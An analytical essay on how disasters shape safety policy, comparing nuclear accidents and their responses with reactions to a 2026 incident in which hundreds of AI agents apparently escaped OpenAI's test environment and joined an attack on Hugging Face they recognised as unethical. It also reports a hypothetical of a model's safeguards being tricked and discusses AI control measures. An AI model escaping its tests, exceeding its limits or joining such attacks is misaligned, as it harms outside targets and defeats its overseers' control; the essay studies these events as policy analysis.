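When an outcome is frightening enough, people think about how bad it would be and hardly consider how likely it is. Cass Sunstein calls this probability neglect. In an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, people would pay a median of $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a painful electric shock and $10 to avoid a 99% chance. To avoid the same chances of losing $20, the medians were $1 and $18. A legislator who reacted to escaped AI agents as those people did to shocks would spend almost as much to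 prevent a remote danger as a nearly certain one.

Legislators may also write rules that fit the last accident too closely. For example, a law requiring developers to cut their test environments off from the internet would address the Hugging Face attack, but not the risks from an agent that a hospital deliberately runs with internet access.

Symbolic action appeals to officials because it is quick and easy. They can hold a hearing, or ban something that is already illegal, and voters may conclude that somebody has dealt with the problem. If Congress has time for only one AI law in a session, passing a symbolic one can mean giving up a much more useful one.

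Slow harms are easy to neglect because no single event puts them in the headlines. Years passed before the Dutch tax authority's false fraud accusations against parents became a scandal. A regulator that reassigns staff after every frightening story will keep taking them away from work on slow harms.

### How a response helps

An incident can break a deadlock over a measure that was already worth adopting, as the Exxon Valdez spill did for the Oil Pollution Act. It can also prompt governments to fund people whose work continues after the public has lost interest. After the Morris worm, for example, the Pentagon funded a computer emergency response team that cost little and that other countries copied.

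An incident can also correct earlier complacency. Before Three Mile Island, regulators and a manufacturer had seen warnings that operators might misread the water level in a reactor, but neither had acted on them. If attention to a risk starts far too low, even a panicky response may bring it closer to the right level.

Disasters can also prompt too little action. *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book that argues for halting the race to superintelligence, cites the example of research that makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them. COVID-19 killed millions of people, and scientists still debate whether it began with a laboratory accident. Even a small chance that it did would seem a good reason to stop the riskiest experiments, which few researchers carry out. Yet in August 2025 such research was still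 largely unrestricted worldwide, although the US government seemed inclined to stop funding it. The supplement adds that the pandemic may have made a ban harder to achieve because the issue had become more partisan.

### Were reactors safer after Three Mile Island?

American reactors ran much more reliably in the decades after the Three Mile Island accident. In 1980 they produced about 56% of the electricity they could have produced running at full power all year, and by the early 2000s they produced about 90%. Unplanned emergency shutdowns fell from several per reactor each year to fewer than one. The industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations probably deserves some of the credit, because it sent experienced staff from other plants to look for the faults that cause such shutdowns. But utilities also had a strong financial reason to keep their reactors running, particularly after many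 states opened their electricity markets to competition in the 1990s.

No American power reactor has melted down since 1979, in more than 4,000 reactor-years of operation (one reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). This record is limited evidence that changes made after that year's accident reduced the risk. If the true rate had been one meltdown per 1,000 reactor-years, the chance of seeing none in 4,000 would have been about 2%, so a rate that high is unlikely. But a 1975 government study estimated the rate at one in 20,000, and at that rate there would have been an 82% chance of no meltdown even if nobody had changed anything. The 1979 accident suggests that this estimate was too optimistic, though it is hard to tell by how much from a single meltdown.

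The new system also overlooked damage at Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant that had the near miss in 1977. In 2002 workers there found that leaking acid had eaten a large hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the cooling water. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had let the plant keep running for several weeks past the date by which it first wanted an inspection.

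The reaction brought these gains, but it also raised the cost of the reactors that were half-built in 1979. Better training, inspections by other plants and a central office to study faults were cheap in comparison, and each addressed a failure that investigators had found, so they very likely pass the test. Whether rebuilding parts of unfinished reactors also passes is much less clear, because there is good evidence of the costs but not of the safety gain.

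### Deaths from saving electricity in Japan

After the Fukushima disaster in 2011, Japan shut down its reactors, which had supplied about 30% of its electricity. Utilities burned more imported fuel, and electricity prices rose. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) estimates that at least 1,280 people died between 2011 and 2014, in 21 cities with 28% of Japan's population, because higher prices led them to use less electricity in very cold weather.

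They concluded that the shutdown contributed to more deaths than the accident, for which they cited a projection of 130 eventual deaths from radiation and an estimate of 1,232 deaths caused by the evacuation. Those add up to slightly more than the 1,280 deaths attributed to the shutdown in the cities, so the conclusion depends on the rest of the country. If other areas reacted in the same way, the national figure would be about 4,600. The evacuation was itself a response to the accident, and counting its deaths with those from the shutdown makes the response look much worse.

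The government also ran large campaigns to save electricity, with targets that varied by region according to how much each had relied on nuclear power. It asked households to use fans where they could and to set air conditioners no lower than 28°C. *Energy Saving May Kill* (He and Tanaka, 2023) compared regions with high and low targets and found that extreme temperatures, especially heat, killed more people where the targets were higher. It estimated nearly 7,710 premature deaths a year. It attributed only 10–30% of the fall in electricity use to higher prices, and appeals and social pressure seem to have mattered more.

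On an annual basis, that is six or seven times the scaled-up figure from Neidell and colleagues, who found extra deaths in winter but not in summer. One study isolates the effect of prices and the other covers the whole campaign, so the figures don't contradict each other. But the gap shows how much the answer depends on what a researcher counts as part of the response.

The deaths attributed to the shutdown should also be weighed against the accidents that Japan's other reactors might have had, not against Fukushima's own death toll, because closing reactors could only prevent future accidents. *Dynamic linear modeling of monthly electricity demand in Japan* describes the shutdown as a temporary closure for mandatory inspections, after which utilities had to show that each plant met new standards. Fukushima had shown that at least one plant could not withstand a foreseeable disaster, so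 checking the others was reasonable, not simply panic. But the closures lasted a long time for inspections, with only five reactors running again by February 2018.

Many of these deaths were avoidable even with every reactor closed. Fear of nuclear power caused the electricity shortage, but officials chose how to divide the cuts. They could have told elderly people to keep their air conditioning on and asked factories and offices to save more electricity.

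### Deaths from coal in Germany

Germany closed ten of its 17 reactors between 2011 and 2017. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, used hourly data to train a model that predicts each power plant's output with and without the closures. The closures cut nuclear output by an average of 53 terawatt-hours a year. Hard-coal plants supplied more than half of the replacement, and imports and gas supplied most of the rest.

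Jarvis and colleagues estimate, in their main analysis, that the extra air pollution killed more than 1,100 people a year. They put the total cost of the closures at $12 billion a year, over 70% of which was the value they assigned to those deaths. A second method, which used readings from pollution monitors near the power plants instead of reported emissions, cut the cost of the deaths from $8.7 billion to $4.3 billion. They prefer the larger figure because it covers more pollutants and tracks how pollution spreads. The monitor method counted only people within 20 kilometres of a plant, which supports their preference, but it only weakly confirms the main result because its estimate is about half as large.

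Later estimates vary even more. *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg*, a 2025 preprint, estimates 5,800 avoidable deaths in total. *The German Nuclear Phase-Out*, by WePlanet, a campaign group that supports nuclear power, estimates 19,200. Most of this difference comes from how much extra fossil fuel each assumes Germany burned because of the phase-out. The preprint attributes 230 million tonnes of greenhouse gases to the phase-out, while WePlanet attributes 730 million because it assumes that coal replaced almost all of the lost output. The number of deaths per million tonnes is similar, at about 25 in both studies and about 30 in the figures from Jarvis and colleagues.

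It is hard to judge whether Germany's reaction to Fukushima improved or distorted its safety priorities, partly because the country had already decided around 2000 to close all its reactors by about 2022. Angela Merkel's government later extended their lives into the 2030s, then cancelled the extension after the accident and returned to something close to the old plan. Many Germans had wanted a phase-out for decades.

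Even so, the German response looks like a clear failure of the test. Jarvis and colleagues cite an estimate that Fukushima will cost between $330 billion and $750 billion over forty years. If the closures cost $12 billion a year, and the only benefit is a lower chance of an accident at the top of that range, they break even when they prevent an annual risk of

$$\frac{12}{750}=0.016$$

or 1.6%, which is one Fukushima every 63 years at those ten reactors. With the lower estimate of deaths, the figure is about 1%. By 2011 the world's reactors had run for roughly 14,500 reactor-years and had two accidents of the highest severity, Chernobyl and Fukushima. At that rate, ten reactors would have about a 0.14% chance a year. The closures would have to be around seven times as effective as that to break even under the more favourable assumption. Somebody who thinks one huge disaster is worse than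 the same number of deaths spread over many years could still defend them, but would have to weight the disaster very heavily.

In a 2015 survey, 81% of Germans supported the nuclear phase-out. Air pollution kills people one at a time, usually through heart or lung disease, and doctors cannot tell which of them would have lived if a reactor had stayed open.

Similar calculations are much harder for AI. A pause in development might also do harm by delaying useful medicines or better defences against hackers. But AI has no operating record comparable to nuclear power's 14,500 reactor-years from which to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, and the outcomes people fear most are far worse than Fukushima. The German case is a good reason to ask what would replace a technology before restricting it, but it doesn't show whether a particular restriction on AI would do more good than harm.

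### What people expect from an AI warning shot

People who worry about AI catastrophe disagree about whether a warning shot would help. Most of them are imagining a disaster that kills many people, so their arguments apply only partly to non-lethal incidents.

lc (2022), in *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, expects a strong reaction. The post answers a common argument that COVID-19 killed millions without making governments take pandemics seriously, so an AI disaster would not make them take AI seriously either. lc replies that people see a pandemic as a natural misfortune, whereas an AI disaster would give them an industry to blame. If journalists could pin millions of deaths on one laboratory, lc expects something close to a shutdown of AI research. The post compares this with the reaction to the attacks of 11 September 2001, which included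 a war in the wrong country but also created agencies with real powers.

lc's main precedent is Three Mile Island, which the post credits with making new American reactors uneconomic. That overstates what the accident did, since orders had collapsed years before. The precedent does support a weaker claim, that an accident nobody died from can lead to expensive rules if the public has an industry to blame.

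Several commenters on *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed* are more pessimistic. Rob Bensinger, who has long written about AI risk, thinks a warning shot could as plausibly speed up the arrival of dangerous AI as delay it. He doubts that one would lead a civilisation that is badly failing at the problem to handle it well, unless it was already close to doing so. Another commenter expects Congress to write rules that make sense to Congress but might accidentally outlaw some of the most promising approaches to safety. Researchers might then treat safety as paperwork and stop thinking about whether their work is right, because people tend to assume that whatever the law allows is acceptable. A third thinks AI projects would restart abroad or in secret, so the world might gain time but still end up with a lower chance of safe AI.

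If Anyone Builds It adds that an incident could start a race to build defences. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, AI companies could respond that the real danger is AI in the wrong hands, and that governments must let them hurry to build an AI that can stop pandemics. If the terrorist got round a model's safeguards with a trick, the companies could say that a smarter model would have noticed. The supplement also argues that an AI capable of killing everybody would not make a clumsy first attempt, so any warning must come from a weaker system, which people can dismiss as a different problem.

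Others think the outcome depends mainly on preparation. In their view, an event moves people only if they already have some idea of what it would mean and can see what to do next. Otherwise the likely result is confusion. Hospitals might blame a software update, a company might blame a contractor, and the public might lose interest before anybody finds the cause. *If Anyone Builds It* points to the invasion of Iraq, where some American officials already wanted to overthrow the government and used the September 2001 attacks as their opportunity, although Iraq had little to do with them. But the example also shows that preparation can lead to a policy that doesn't address the danger.

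Some campaigners think no disaster is necessary, and a few find it grim that colleagues hope for one. These campaigners argue that politicians could often wait for a disaster before acting on other technologies because their own lives were not at risk, but with AI they might be. They add that governments took nuclear weapons seriously before anyone had exploded one, that public concern about AI rose quickly in 2026, and that job losses alone might create the will to act. Sceptics reply that most people respond to vivid events and not to arguments about the future.

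### Where they part

Part of the disagreement is only about the size of the incident. lc discusses a disaster on the scale of COVID-19, and one commenter agrees that one that large would bring strong rules but doubts that a small incident would. The weak official response to the Hugging Face attack supports this doubt.

A deeper disagreement is about whether governments lack fear or understanding. lc's argument mostly depends on people being angry at a company. Bensinger's doubts are stronger if the hard part is knowing what to do, because people can start to care within a day of a shock but can't learn from it how AI systems fail. The Engagious focus groups partly support both sides, because the story of the July attack made catastrophe seem plausible to participants, but fear of it did little to help them choose between policies.

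They also differ over whether AI can be regulated effectively at all. One commenter argued that regulation could be very effective if building a dangerous system takes specialised hardware that only large companies can afford, but would work about as badly as bans on strong encryption if anybody could build one on a ten-year-old laptop. By that reasoning, rules prompted by an incident at a large company are more likely to work while the most dangerous models still need that company's computers.

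Another question is whether engineers can learn from an AI failure. If Anyone Builds It contrasts AI with the Apollo 1 fire of 1967, which killed three astronauts. NASA understood its spacecraft well enough to trace the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaking pipe, and fixed the design. AI developers, according to the supplement, mostly retrain a model until the bad behaviour becomes rare, without knowing why it occurred. The July investigation falls between these two cases. Investigators could reconstruct what the agents did and read much of their written reasoning, and OpenAI could find the holes in its test environment. But nobody has explained with anything like NASA's precision what in the model led hundreds of agents to join an attack they recognised as unethical.

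A law that takes 16 months to pass is useful if the danger is ten years away but may be useless if it is two years away. This is one reason people who expect very powerful AI soon tend to be less hopeful about warning shots, even when they agree with lc about how strong the reaction would be.

The evidence from 2026 tends to support those who stress preparation. The AI Kill Switch Act appeared two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and the campaign for a ban on superintelligence had been running since the previous year. OpenAI also invited security teams to apply for its models in the same announcement that disclosed the attack, which is some sign of the predicted turn to defence. The strong, general crackdown that lc describes did not come, but a break-in without casualties was not a fair test of that prediction.

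### What the 2026 responses cover

| Risk | What the responses do about it | What they leave |
|---|---|---|
| Agents escape from a developer's tests | OpenAI isolates and monitors its tests better; the accord promises controls; the EU asks about test environments | No binding standard for test environments |
| Agents exceed their limits while customers use them | The accord covers models in use; one bill would require a way to throttle them | Developers that did not sign, and the businesses that run agents |
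| People misuse models | The EU asks how companies monitor use | No new duty to prevent misuse |
| AI systems harm individuals | Almost nothing | Fabricated images, wrongful decisions and harmful chatbots |

The responses focus on the failure that made the news. This isn't a fault in itself, since a response to one failure doesn't need to cover unrelated risks, and older laws and other campaigns deal with some of those. Britain's offence of creating sexualised images, for example, came into force after the Grok affair and was not prompted by the Hugging Face incident.

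These measures do mildly well on this test. OpenAI's changes fixed faults that had let its agents attack another company, and several competitors had similar faults. The burden so far looks small, mainly some delayed training runs and engineers' time, and even a modest reduction in the chance of a serious escape would justify it. The benefit is uncertain because few outsiders can check the new controls and some of them are specific to the way these agents got out.

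Neglecting misuse is harder to defend. The 2025 espionage campaign and the Mexican breach, in which people directed the models, seem to have done more damage to outsiders than the July attack. The same skills make a model dangerous whether it acts on its own or on a criminal's instructions. An auditor who checks only that a model stays inside its test environment will miss the risk of misuse.

### Did promises take the place of law?

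A voluntary promise can reduce pressure for a binding rule. Nuclear executives hoped for this when they set up their own inspection institute after Three Mile Island. Some of the forecasters who expected government restrictions to come late cited companies' restraint as a reason. President Trump can now point to the White House accord whenever Congress proposes something stricter.

The timing suggests that the accord did not cause legislation to fail in 2026. On 16 September, almost two weeks before the signing, reporters were already describing the chance of a law before the midterm elections as essentially gone. Ten days after the signing, the White House demanded that companies report incidents immediately, so even the administration that negotiated the accord was not satisfied with it. OpenAI also backed mandatory reporting in Australia after the accord. The accord's real effect on legislation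 will show in 2027, when a new Congress decides whether the companies have kept their word.

Whether the trade is a good one depends on how much weaker the promise is. Suppose a law would prevent 60% of the harm from escaped agents and has a 25% chance of passing, so that it prevents 15% on average. A promise on its own prevents 5%. If companies make the promise, the chance of the law falls to $p$, and the two together do better than the law alone when

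$$60p+5(1-p)>15,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p>0.18$$

The promise is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a law from 25% to 20%, but harmful if it lowers it to 15%. A stronger promise could justify a larger drop. If it prevented 15% of the harm by itself, it would be worth having even if the law became impossible. The outside audits that companies agreed to arrange by the end of December matter because they will give the first indication of how strong this promise is.

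### Does fear of catastrophe crowd out present harms?

The argument that fear of an AI catastrophe distorts safety priorities is several years old. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how people assess extreme risks in public, quotes a 2023 editorial in the journal Nature that urged readers to "[s]top talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editorial called fearmongering about human extinction unconstructive. A committee of Britain's House of Lords also thought such fears exaggerated, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The committee did not want them to distract policymakers from cyberattacks, terrorist content, disinformation and sexual abuse material, though it accepted that a catastrophe could not be ruled out.

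The article on the Global Digital Compact raises the concern that wealthy countries and companies use distant dangers to attract investment while paying little attention to people whom AI already harms, many of them in poorer countries. An AI company may well prefer a debate about superintelligence to one about its treatment of the workers who label its data. But the argument is weaker for an event like the Hugging Face attack, which drew attention to the company's own negligence.

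The best evidence on public opinion is against crowding out. In their headline experiments, Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent drop in concern about present harms. In the first experiment, headlines about catastrophe made people slightly more likely to think AI could cause immediate harms. In the second, they lowered people's ratings of how serious those harms would be by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. That drop fell just short of statistical significance after a correction for the number of hypotheses, and it did not reappear in the third and largest experiment, which had 4,800 participants. In that experiment, people also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than catastrophic ones, and more likely to do so, whichever headlines they had read.

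These results apply to concern, which people can have more of without giving anything up. Legislative time is limited, so a committee that spends October on escaped agents cannot spend the same hours on wrongful benefit decisions. Participants in the experiments also saw five headlines and their opening lines only once, which is much less exposure than a summer of news coverage.

Events in 2026 offer only hints about whether legislators' attention shifted. In September, British members of Parliament asked for legislation in response to deepfakes and the misuse of biometric data, but in November the prime minister prioritized an international agreement on human control of AI. The agreement seems to have crowded out the domestic legislation, although governments delay domestic bills for many other reasons. In the United States, candidates kept talking about children's use of chatbots and the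 cost of electricity throughout the autumn, even though escaped agents were in the news almost every week.

A researcher could test whether such reactions divert attention from present harms by counting the committee hearings, agency staff and enforcement cases devoted to those harms in the year before July 2026 and the year after. Some measures would not involve a trade-off. A duty to report incidents, or an independent auditor with access to a company's records, can help both victims of fabricated images and companies attacked by AI agents, provided that legislators do not limit it to catastrophes. California's reporting law has such a limit, and its threshold excludes most of the harm that AI has caused so far.
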